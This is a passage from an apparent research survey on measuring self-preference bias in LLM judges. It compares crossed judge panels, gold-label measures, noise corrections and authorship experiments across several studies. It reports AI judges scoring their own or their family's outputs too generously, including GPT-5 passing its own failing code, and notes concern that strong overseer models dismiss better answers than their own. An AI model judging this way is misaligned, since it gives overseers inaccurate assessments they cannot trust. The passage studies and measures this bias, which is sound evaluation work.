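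Qwen's +1.69 is misleading because the additive model is based on the assumption that Qwen would mark down its own weak answers as far as other judges do. In fact, Qwen barely distinguished good answers from bad ones, giving every model between 7.87 and 8.02. Zhu and colleagues see Qwen's tie for first place under its own judgement as consistent with self-preference, but a judge that gave everyone an 8 would produce much the same result. Qwen scored Llama's fairly weak answers only about 0.1 below those of the top three, which suggests that without favouritism it would have given itself about 7.8, making its favouritism closer to 0.2 points.

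The three strongest models are close in quality, so differences in how judges respond to quality matter less. Each judge's favouritism can be estimated using either of the other two judges, and the two estimates agree to within about 0.01 points. Treating the averages as independent gives a margin of error of a little over 0.2, so only GPT's +0.67 is clearly above zero. Gemini gave its own answers 9.88 out of 10, which left little room for favouritism to show.

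The check fails on the study's other benchmark, MindEval, which scores simulated therapy sessions from 1 to 5. Claude's estimated favouritism is +1.11 with GPT as the second judge but +0.68 with Gemini, a larger gap than sampling error would easily explain. Gemini, like Claude, rated Claude's sessions far above those of the other models, while GPT gave them a smaller lead. Claude seems to favour its own sessions, but the additive model cannot measure by how much.

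#### Averaging over the panel

*CyclicJudge* was designed to reproduce a panel's average score with fewer judge calls, not to measure favouritism. It rotates the judges so that each scores an equal share of a generator's outputs. With five judge calls per question on MT-bench, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 20% of simulated runs under rotation, compared with 51% when one random judge did all the scoring.

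But the panel average includes each model's score for itself. GPT's favouritism of 0.67 adds about 0.13 points to its average across five judges, while Claude's adds about 0.03. GPT leads Claude by 0.11 points (8.72 to 8.61), so favouritism could account for almost all of that lead.

Removing each model's score for itself unfairly drops Gemini from first place to third, because it loses its most generous judge while the others keep theirs. Correcting for the judges' leniency as well puts Gemini back in first place, and GPT and Claude are almost level.

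The statistical model behind *CyclicJudge* cannot make this correction because it analyses each generator separately. Claude's offset when judging its own work therefore combines leniency and favouritism. If Claude favoured itself more on some questions than others, that variation would end up in the residual, the part of the scores that the model treats as noise. Zhu and colleagues also note that any bias shared by the whole panel remains in the average.

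### Eight models ranking medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* is a larger crossed study of eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 clinical questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical information platform. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without the models' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked the eight from best to worst.

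The study reports three measures of self-preference. Answer Rank Bias is how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other seven judges do on average, which controls for both the answer's quality and the judge's leniency. Answer Score Bias makes the same comparison with scores, so it controls for quality but not leniency. Own-Answer Win Rate is the share of rival answers that a judge ranks below its own, which controls for leniency but not quality.

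| Judge | Answer Rank Bias (places) | Answer Score Bias (points) | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
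| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The average Answer Rank Bias of 1.22 places has a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26. Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them much higher, which is what a strict judge that favours itself would do. Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rival answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first.

The average Answer Score Bias is 0.17 points. Leniency cancels out of this average, as in the three-model example, so it estimates the panel's average favouritism. A bonus that small can still move an answer several places, because the average scores of the five middle-ranked models were within 0.25 points of each other.

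#### How promoting one answer demotes the others

Suppose a fair ranking would put a judge's own answer fifth out of eight, but the judge puts it third. The answers that were third and fourth each drop one place. The judge's answer gains two places, while the other seven lose an average of 2/7 of a place each.

If judges promote their own answers by d places on average, the other judges' rankings of each answer are d/7 places worse on average. Answer Rank Bias includes both effects:

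average Answer Rank Bias = d + d/7 = 8d/7

For an average of 1.22, this gives the earlier split of 1.07 places from promotion and 0.15 from demotion by rivals. The split holds on average even if some judges are much more partial than others. With three judges, demotion by rivals would contribute d/2, so results from panels of different sizes are not directly comparable.

The effect on an individual answer can be larger than 0.15, but a judge that promotes its own answer can push any other answer down by at most one place. At least 1.94 of Sol's 2.94 places must therefore have another explanation. Rivals promoting their own answers could in principle account for all of Opus's 0.97. Opus almost always ranked its own answer first, while the other judges ranked it second on average. A rival that moves its own answer to the top pushes an Opus answer from first to second.

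#### Own model or own family?

The study also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. The researchers say this comparison cannot separate favouritism towards a judge's own model from favouritism towards its family, because the family average includes both.

But the two averages together do separate them, if both give every judge equal weight. The ranks in a list of eight always average 4.5. An Answer Rank Bias of 1.22 then puts a judge's own answer at 3.43 on average, and the family figure of 1.27 gives the other two averages:

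| Answer by | Average rank |
|---|---|
| The judge's own model | 3.43 |
| The other model in its family | 3.66 |
| A model from another family | 4.82 |

Every model's answers count equally in each row, so differences in quality cannot explain the gaps. Judges ranked their sibling's answers 1.16 places higher than judges from other families ranked them. They ranked their own answers only 0.23 places higher than their sibling's. Most of the self-preference in this study therefore seems to be family preference. These are averages over eight judges, so a few judges could still strongly prefer their own answers to their sibling's.

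#### Changing the rubric, names and task

The researchers repeated the ranking on 100 questions without the five criteria, in case the judges were just rewarding the style those criteria encouraged. The average bias was +1.26 places, almost the same as before. On another 200 questions, they told the judges which model had written each answer. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 (95% interval for the change −0.148 to −0.040). The judges evidently favoured their own answers even without seeing names, so hiding names would do little to prevent the bias.

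A second task used 200 standardised-patient scenarios, in which a model acting as the doctor talks to a simulated patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend by length. Qwen 3.5 122B went from the best-ranked model after two turns to the worst after eight, and its win rate when it was the judge fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Yet at every length it ranked its own conversations higher than the other judges did. Win rates alone would have made this fall in quality look like a fall in favouritism.

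Each model gave only one answer per question, and each judging condition ran once, so the study does not measure how much the results would vary between runs. Physicians' reviews of the answers are also incomplete. Where a judge disagrees with the rest of the panel, the judge may be right.

### Letting judges respond differently to quality

Qwen's scores on MT-bench showed what can go wrong when the additive model assumes that every judge responds equally to quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues relax that assumption by using human scores as a measure of quality. With some symbols changed to match those used here, their regression is

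score = α + l(j) + β(j)·h + f(j)·[own model] + λ(F)·[same family] + η(d) + ε

Here h is the human score for the output, and β(j) is how much judge j's score changes when h rises by one. The term λ(F) is favouritism towards other models in family F, η(d) allows for differences between criteria, and ε is noise. A judge like Qwen would have a β close to zero, so the regression would predict that it marks its own weak answers down only slightly.

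The study collected 5,364 responses from nine models to 596 prompts, and three trained people scored each response on six criteria. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while two older Claude models showed almost no favouritism. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured responses from other models in their families. Both the favouritism and the differences between models were small. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.02 apart on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the favouritism was about the same size.

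Errors in the human scores could create an effect that small. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests only about half of the variation in a three-person average reflects real differences in quality. If a judge's own responses were really 0.04 better than the others, the regression would attribute about 0.02 to quality, and the other 0.02 would appear as favouritism. The low alpha may exaggerate the problem, since most responses scored near the top and all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time.

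To test whether the result depended on the human scores, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced them with the average scores of judges from one model family. They removed that family's own responses and judgements from the analysis, so that no family was used to measure the quality of its own work. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves. This makes annotator error a less likely explanation, though the LLM judges may share mistakes that people would not make.

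### When judges have an answer key

Favouritism may have less effect when judges check facts than when they assess overall quality. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 real papers and had twelve AI systems review them. A panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash decided whether each review had found each error. Eight of the systems each used a single model from one of the judges' families, which made it possible to test whether judges favoured reviews from their own family.

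For each of those eight systems, the researchers compared the number of detections credited by the judge from its own family with the average number credited by the other two judges. They also adjusted for each judge's generosity across all the systems. On the astrophysics papers, the OpenAI judge credited GPT-5.5's simplest reviewing setup with 1.4 percentage points more detections than the other judges did. But that judge was the most generous overall, and after the adjustment the difference was −1.0 points.

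The adjusted difference, averaged over the eight systems, was −1.31 points on the astrophysics papers (95% interval −2.36 to −0.34) and −0.05 on the machine-learning papers (−0.73 to 0.65). Favouritism would have made these differences positive.

A second test looked at cases where one judge disagreed with the other two. If all three were equally likely to dissent, the judge from the reviewer's family would be the dissenter a third of the time. Favouritism should make that judge more likely to be the only one crediting a detection, but it was the only one in 16.9% of such cases for astrophysics and 24.3% for machine learning.

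The judges had a description of each inserted error, which left little room for favouritism, and all three agreed on 93.5% of decisions. They agreed much less on whether a problem raised in a review of an unaltered paper was real. The test did not cover those decisions, where favouritism could have had more effect. The judges were also different models from the ones that wrote the reviews, so the test could detect only family favouritism.

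### Taste, family style and shared mistakes

A crossed design cannot separate favouritism from a preference for a style that the judge happens to use itself. Suppose judge A adds a point to any answer with bullet points and the other judges don't. If 80% of A's answers have bullet points but only 20% of the other models' answers do, A appears to favour its own work by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. Comparing only answers with bullet points would remove this effect, but researchers can do that only for features they think to measure.

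A similar problem can arise with factual questions. A reader commenting on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggests that a judge implicitly answers the question itself and compares its answer with the one it is grading. Two runs of the same model are more likely to make the same mistake than two different models. The judge would then accept more of its own model's wrong answers, even if it did not recognise them as its own. The ranking would still be unfair, and training the judge to ignore authorship would not fix it.

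Models from the same family can make an innocent judge look biased. Suppose A and B are siblings that each add a point to anything either of them writes, while C is fair. If all the work deserves a 5, the scores are:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's work | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| B's work | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| C's work | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The additive model estimates no favouritism by A or B and 1 point by C. In its estimates, A and B appear as generous judges who write better than C, so C's fair score for itself looks inflated. The ninth score doesn't reveal the mistake, because the three leniency gaps are consistent with each other. A three-model study should therefore use models from three unrelated families. Measuring family favouritism separately also takes at least three families, with more than one model from each family being tested.

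Mistakes that all the judges make go undetected, as does a shared preference for AI writing, and adding more judges with the same weakness will not help. In a small example from Zubeldia and colleagues, one of the researchers checked 132 of the panel's decisions on a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with 127. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a review with finding an error that the researcher thought the review had missed.

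## Measuring quality from outside the judge

A crossed design estimates quality from the judges' own scores, so a mistake that every judge makes counts as quality. A gold label comes from a source other than the judges, such as an answer key, a program's tests or a human rating. With gold labels, a researcher can find the cases where the judge's own answer was worse and count how often the judge chose it anyway.

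Suppose two judges each compare their own answers with a rival's on 1,000 questions, and an answer key shows that exactly one of the two answers is right each time.

| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answer was right | 900 | 300 |
| Of these, judge chose its own answer | 880 | 200 |
| Judge's own answer was wrong | 100 | 700 |
| Of these, judge chose its own answer | 80 | 280 |
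| Win rate the judge gave itself | 96% | 48% |
| Win rate by the answer key | 90% | 30% |

The strong judge chose its own output twice as often as the weak judge chose its own, but the strong judge was usually right to do so. Researchers have summarised such counts in several ways, and different summaries can rank the same two judges in opposite orders.

### Subtracting the gold judgment

*Beyond the Surface* takes the win rate a judge gives its own answers and subtracts the win rate those answers deserve. In the table, this gives +6 points for the strong judge and +18 for the weak one. The study calls the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, and writes it in the terms of the Bradley–Terry model:

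DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Here δ is how much better the judge's answer is than the rival's, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and E is the average over all questions.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the study instead used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The judges came from other families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2). They compared answers in pairs, on 500 examples each of general requests, German-to-English translation and questions that test truthfulness.

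Subtracting the panel's win rate can change whether a judge looks partial. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. The panel gave them 54.5%, more than either model did, so Qwen no longer looks slightly partial to its own answers.

Small DBG scores need careful interpretation. If a judge and the panel disagree on a fifth of 500 examples, the margin of error is about 4 points. The same bias also produces a smaller score when one model is far better than the other, because a win rate near 100% has little room to rise. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored +2.6 points and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored +0.6. But the panel gave Qwen only 60.2% of the wins and QwQ 92.4%. On the log-odds scale, where b is measured, their biases are nearly equal, at roughly 0.11 for Qwen and 0.09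 for QwQ.

The more serious problem is that a weak judge can get a high DBG score without favouring itself. A judge that chooses at random gives itself a win rate of 50%, so if its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score is +42. *Beyond the Surface* concludes that larger models favour themselves less, because Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version, but random judging could also produce a score as high as the smaller model's.

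### Justified and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided model-made labels by using tasks with checkable answers: 500 maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions of fact (MMLU) and short Python programs that must pass tests (MBPP+). They kept only the cases where either the judge or its rival was right, but not both, and calculated two quantities:

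justified share = (own answer chosen and right) / (own answer chosen)

harmful rate = (own answer chosen and wrong) / (own answer wrong)

The justified share and the harmful rate have different denominators. The justified share is the fraction of the judge's choices of its own answer that were correct, while the harmful rate is the fraction of its wrong answers that it still chose. In the table above, the strong judge has a justified share of 880/960 = 92% and a harmful rate of 80/100 = 80%, and the weak judge has 200/480 = 42% and 280/700 = 40%. The weak judge is three times as biased as the strong one by DBG score but half as biased by harmful rate. It made more harmful choices overall (280 against 80), although the strong judge was more likely to choose its own answer when that answer was wrong.

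The study used eleven judge models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from a tiny Llama model to GPT-4o. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code. They also chose their own answers more often, and most of those choices were justified. For maths, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answers were justified, as were 95.2% of a 70B Llama model's. For facts and code, both models' shares were between 81% and 89%.

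Overall, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer 55% of the time on maths questions and 52% on factual ones. When it was wrong and its rival was right, those rates rose to 86% and 73%. In such cases, more capable models chose their own wrong answers more often on both tasks, though the trend was less clear on code. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, and warn that a strong model used to oversee others might dismiss better answers than its own.

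The study leaves out questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which are the cases where a judge could choose by taste without contradicting the answer key. The labels also cover only correctness. A judge that chooses the clearer of two explanations, even though it ends in the wrong number, may be interpreting "which is better?" as a question about more than correctness.

### When the judge cannot tell

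A model that answers a question wrongly often can't identify the right answer, so it may be unable to recognise a wrong answer from any source. This problem is worse with strong models, because the few questions they fail are the hard ones. A high harmful rate could therefore reflect the judge's inability to answer the questions rather than favouritism towards its own work.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, propose a control for this, the Evaluator Quality Baseline. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to a better reference answer, they find another model, the proxy, whose answer also lost to that reference. The judge then compares the proxy's answer with the reference, just as it compared its own. If s is the probability that the judge picks the losing answer, the difference for question x is

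Δ(x) = s(x, judge's own losing answer) − s(x, proxy's losing answer)

and the test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

t = mean(Δ) / √(Var(Δ) / N)

The null hypothesis is that the true mean is zero or less, meaning the judge is no more likely to pick its own losing answers than another model's. When several proxies failed the same question, the researchers average over them.

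Subtracting the baseline reverses the order of two judges in the study. On the Python tasks, Qwen2.5-3B gave its own failed programs an average probability of 50.1%, while Qwen2.5-72B gave its own 25.8%. But the small model gave other models' failed programs 50.5%, so its corrected figure is −0.4 points. The large model gave other models' failed programs only 15.5%, so its corrected figure is 10.3 points. That is the highest of the eleven judges on these tasks, although its raw figure was among the lowest.

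The baseline also explains Qwen2.5-0.5B's DBG score of 41.7 points. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and labels from *Beyond the Surface* and found that the model chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time. Its score therefore arose because it could not tell better answers from worse ones.

### How much of the earlier evidence survives

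Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, including those by the two separate Chen teams. They used 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Their main table has 54 results, one for each judge on each dataset.

| Task | Results | Significant after the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 11 | 2 |
| Questions of fact (MMLU) | 11 | 7 |
| Python programs (MBPP+) | 11 | 7 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 1 |
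| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 5 |
| Translation | 3 | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 3 |
| News summaries | 4 | 0 |

Different versions of the text give different meanings to the study's two headline figures, 51% and 89.6%, but the table shows what each one measures. The 51% is the share of results that remain statistically significant, 28 out of 54. The 89.6% is the average percentage by which subtracting the proxy's figure reduces the harmful rate, across the 50 results other than news summaries. On maths, for instance, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 54.1% to 20.0 points, a reduction of 63%.

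The conference's page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the second figure, 89.6%, differently. Its abstract applies it to the findings that survive, and its lay summary says that real self-preference is absent in 89.6% of instances. Neither description matches the table, in which about half of the results survive.

Even when read correctly, the 89.6% sounds more damaging than it is, because it is measured against a harmful rate of zero, and even an unbiased judge makes some errors. Suppose a judge picks other models' wrong answers 50% of the time and its own 60%. Subtracting the baseline removes 83% of its harmful rate, yet authorship has still raised its error rate by a fifth, from 50% to 60%.

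A result that loses significance also doesn't prove that the judge is unbiased. Strong models make few mistakes, so the maths results for the larger Qwen models rest on 20 to 30 examples each. Qwen2.5-7B's corrected figure on maths was 9.4 points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). If no judge had any bias, 54 tests at the 5% level would produce about three significant results by chance, far fewer than the 28 observed.

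#### Do strong models still defend their errors?

Chen and colleagues' finding about strong models partly holds after correction. On questions of fact, the corrected figures for the Qwen2.5 models rise steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3B through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 to 19.3 at 72B. The figures for the four Llama models also rise, from −12.6 to 23.3. On maths, however, only the two largest Qwen models show a significant effect, and the figures for all the Llama models are negative.

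Some of the remaining preference could come from judges repeating their own mistakes and accepting any answer that agrees with them. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only proxies that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, the corrected figure was 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, with standard errors of about 2.4. For the other eight judges, it was zero or below. Agreement with the final answer therefore does not explain the preference in three of the four largest models.

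#### Wrong answers that are not equally bad

The baseline assumes that two losing answers are about equally tempting to the judge, but the label shows only that both lost. GPT-4's results on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles suggest how this assumption can fail. GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries an average probability of 49.2%, and other models' losing summaries 67.0%. The gap could reflect a difference in quality rather than a bias against itself, because the proxy models included DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, newer models whose losing summaries may have come much closer to winning.

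The opposite error is possible when the judge is the strongest writer in the group, because its wrong answers may be unusually convincing to everyone. Across judges and datasets, the proxies' overall win rates correlated closely with the judge's own (0.85), which limits the problem without ruling it out for a single model. A second judge would help, as it did in the crossed designs. If other judges also pick Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers more often than the proxies', the answers are persuasive, and Qwen's own preference for them need not be favouritism.

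#### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues also found that judges favoured fewer of their own wrong answers when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues call the evidence for this limited once the baseline is applied. But in their own tables, the corrected figure is lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 cases where both versions exist. The exceptions are large. For example, Qwen2.5-14B's corrected figure on maths rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points with reasoning.

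### Yes-or-no criteria

Many newer benchmarks replace the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of criteria that an output either meets or doesn't. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether this reduces favouritism. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged their own and each other's outputs. A program could check every criterion in two of the benchmarks. IFEval gives instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, from which the study used 5,685 tests.

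They start from the criteria that an output fails, and calculate how often the judge passes them by mistake. The measure of self-preference is a ratio:

ratio = (false passes on the judge's own outputs) / (average false passes on outputs by unrelated models)

The numerator and denominator are both rates, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator serves a similar purpose to the proxy in the Evaluator Quality Baseline, but it covers all of the other models' failures instead of failures on the same question.

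On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but most were close to it. The ratios on LiveCodeBench were larger:

| Judge | False passes, own programs | False passes, unrelated models' programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

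A ratio exaggerates the bias of an accurate judge because it divides by a small number. GPT-5's 20.2 and Maverick's 1.3 correspond to gaps of 36 and 20 percentage points. GPT-5's programs also failed only 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly marked 128 of them as passed. If it had been the only judge of its own programs, those errors would have added about 2 points to its score.

#### Are GPT-5's mistakes just harder to spot?

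GPT-5 fails mostly on programs that all the judges find hard to assess, so Pombal and colleagues held test difficulty constant by comparing only tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed outputs 7.1 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's, 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. The intervals are wide because each comparison has fewer than 250 tests, but the lowest bound is still about 3.

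This is good evidence that GPT-5 is especially likely to miss its own bugs, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 scores a program higher because it wrote it. When judging, GPT-5 may repeat the mistake it made when writing the program, while the other model's program may have failed for a different reason. The same-error comparison that Roytburg and colleagues made would help separate these explanations, but their largest judges were older and much weaker than GPT-5.

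#### Matching on length and familiarity

Longer outputs are harder to check, so Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by length and compared each judge's own outputs with others of similar length. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio for the twelve judges was 0.9 among the shortest outputs and between 2.7 and 5.3 in the other three groups, so length differences can't explain most of the effect. On IFEval, the ratio stayed between 1.0 and 1.2 with no trend.

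They also matched outputs on perplexity for the nine judges with public weights, to test whether judges pass text because it is familiar to them. In the most familiar quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The other quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative. This control is rough, because a judge's own programs may be the most familiar even within the top quarter. It also excludes GPT-5, which has the largest effect.

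When the same nine judges had to guess which programs were theirs, the ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. Recognition may be causing the leniency, or a model may tend to identify programs it finds convincing as its own.

### When the gold label is another model

The third benchmark in the study, HealthBench, contains 5,000 conversations about health and has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models, one from each family. After adjusting for GPT-5's general leniency, they found that it overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 compared with the panel. But the panel also gave GPT-5 the highest score, and GPT-5 may have noticed strengths that weaker judges missed.

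If a judge gives its own outputs f points of extra credit and the panel gives the same outputs p points, comparing the two yields f − p. The comparison therefore understates the judge's favouritism when the panel also favours those outputs, and can make a fair judge look biased when the panel favours the rival's. GPT-oss-120B was on the HealthBench panel and had a ratio of 1.00. When Pombal and colleagues removed its family from the panel, the ratio rose to 1.26. GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67, while most of the others hardly changed.

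A majority vote among judges removes errors only if the judges make different ones. Three judges who each err 20% of the time produce a majority that errs 10.4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 20% if their errors are identical. Pombal and colleagues measured shared errors on LiveCodeBench tests that every model had failed, where the right verdict is always "fail" and any agreement above chance must come from shared mistakes. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.15 on those tests and 0.31 on a small set of similar cases from IFEval.

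A five-model panel also graded LiveCodeBench, where the true results are known. When GPT-5's code failed a test, the panel marked it as passed 4.2 times as often as it did for unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two other models must have made the same mistake each time. A researcher who used this panel's verdicts as gold labels would count many of GPT-5's bugs as working code and miss much of GPT-5's self-preference.

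The panel in *Beyond the Surface* raises a similar worry. On 100 requests, it agreed with human annotators about which answer was better 74% of the time. That is a kappa of about 0.43, where kappa corrects for chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Roytburg and colleagues found kappas of 0.60 to 0.68 between the panel's own members. The samples differ and the annotators may have been inconsistent, but the gap could also come from preferences that the models share with each other but not with people.

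### When the labels are noisy

Random errors in gold labels distort the harmful rate even though they favour nobody, and the distortion depends on how good the judge's answers are.

Wrong gold labels can make even a perfect judge, one that always picks the better answer, seem to favour its own work. If the label is wrong 10% of the time and 900 of the judge's 1,000 answers are better than the rival's, 90 of those will be labelled worse, along with 90 of the 100 that really are worse. The judge correctly picks the first 90, so its measured harmful rate (the share of its answers labelled worse that it still picks) is 90/180 = 50%. A second perfect judge with only 300 better answers would have 30 of them labelled worse, along with 630 that really are worse, for a harmful rate of 30/660 = 4.5%. Label noise alone can therefore produce the pattern that Chen and colleagues found, in which strong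 models seem more likely to pick their own answers when those answers are worse.

Label noise also distorts the DBG score. It lowers the strong model's measured win rate from 90% to 82%, so a perfect judge scores +8 points on that model. The weak model's rate rises from 30% to 34%, so the same judge scores −4 there. If the errors are random and their rate e is known, the true win rate is (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e), which turns 82% back into 90%.

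Label errors probably explain little of the result on maths, because answer keys and test suites contain few of them. Subjective tasks are more vulnerable, because a 10% error rate is modest for verdicts on helpfulness. The Evaluator Quality Baseline helps only if the labels are wrong about the proxies' answers as often as about the judge's. In the table of surviving evidence, 11 of the 14 results that rely on the panel from *Beyond the Surface* remain significant, compared with 17 of the 36 based on checkable answers. The panel-labelled datasets are larger, which makes significance easier to reach, but label errors could also have contributed to the difference.

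Human ratings have the same weakness, as the low agreement among Spiliopoulou and colleagues' annotators showed. Using several raters per output reduces random error, and having some outputs rated twice shows how much is left. Neither step removes a bias that the raters share, such as a dislike of machine-sounding prose. That dislike largely cancels out when both answers come from models, so human labels are more trustworthy for measuring own-model favouritism than a preference for AI writing. If it is too expensive to have people rate everything, they can check a small random sample of the panel's verdicts, as long as it includes enough cases where the judge and the panel disagree.

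## Experiments that change authorship and hold quality fixed

Gold labels let a researcher adjust for quality after the judge has given its verdict. An experiment can instead keep quality the same and change who wrote the output, or whom the prompt names as its author. If the verdict then changes, quality cannot be the reason. Paired rendering did this with terse and elaborate versions of the same statements. For authorship, researchers have tried four approaches:

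| Experiment | What changes | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-quality pairs | Whether the judge's own model wrote one of the answers | The answers' scores from outside judges | Preference for own answers, whatever the cause |
| Author labels | The author stated in the prompt | The output | Reaction to a stated author |
| Rewriting | The wording | The content, if the rewrite is faithful | Effect of style, including any gain in clarity |
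| Training or steering | The judge | The outputs | Effect of that change to the judge |

These experiments can also help explain why a judge favours its own work. It may recognise the text as its own and score it higher for that reason. It may score familiar text higher, as *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes, and would then also favour equally predictable text by other authors. Or it may respond to being told who the author is, rather than to the text itself. Hiding the author's name rules out only this last cause.

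### Pairs of answers with equal scores

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria, and the researchers averaged the scores. They treated two answers to the same request as equal if their averages were within 0.25 points, the smallest step on the scale. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested tying a bag of vinegar around it. Their answers averaged 9.25 and 9.375, so they counted as equal.

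Each model then chose between its own answer and the equal ones, seeing every pair in both orders. Some judges contradict themselves when the order changes, so Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline. It comes from pairs of equal answers by two other models, with one answer designated as the target:

self-preference = (share of pairs where the judge chose its own answer both times) − (share of other pairs where it chose the target both times)

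Eight of the 20 models significantly preferred their own answers, nine significantly preferred other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. These five show the range:

| Judge | Chose own answer both times | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
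| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

The researchers also checked whether each judge could pick the better of two answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Thirteen judges did so at least 80% of the time. Six of them still favoured their own answers and four favoured other models' answers, in each case by more than 8 points, so being able to spot a better answer doesn't make a judge fair. DeepSeek-R1 (55%) and Kimi K2 Thinking (51%) did little better than chance, which is surprising for strong reasoning models. The required one-letter reply may not have suited them.

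#### What the baseline removes

The baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't cancel a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, though they intend it to. Every pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, it picks the target in exactly one of those two counts. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, regardless of its tastes.

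Suppose a judge always chooses the answer with more bullet points, and its own answers always have more. It will choose its own answer 100% of the time, and if its baseline is 50%, the formula gives 50 points of self-preference. Claude's negative figure could likewise mean that Claude prefers a style its own answers lack.

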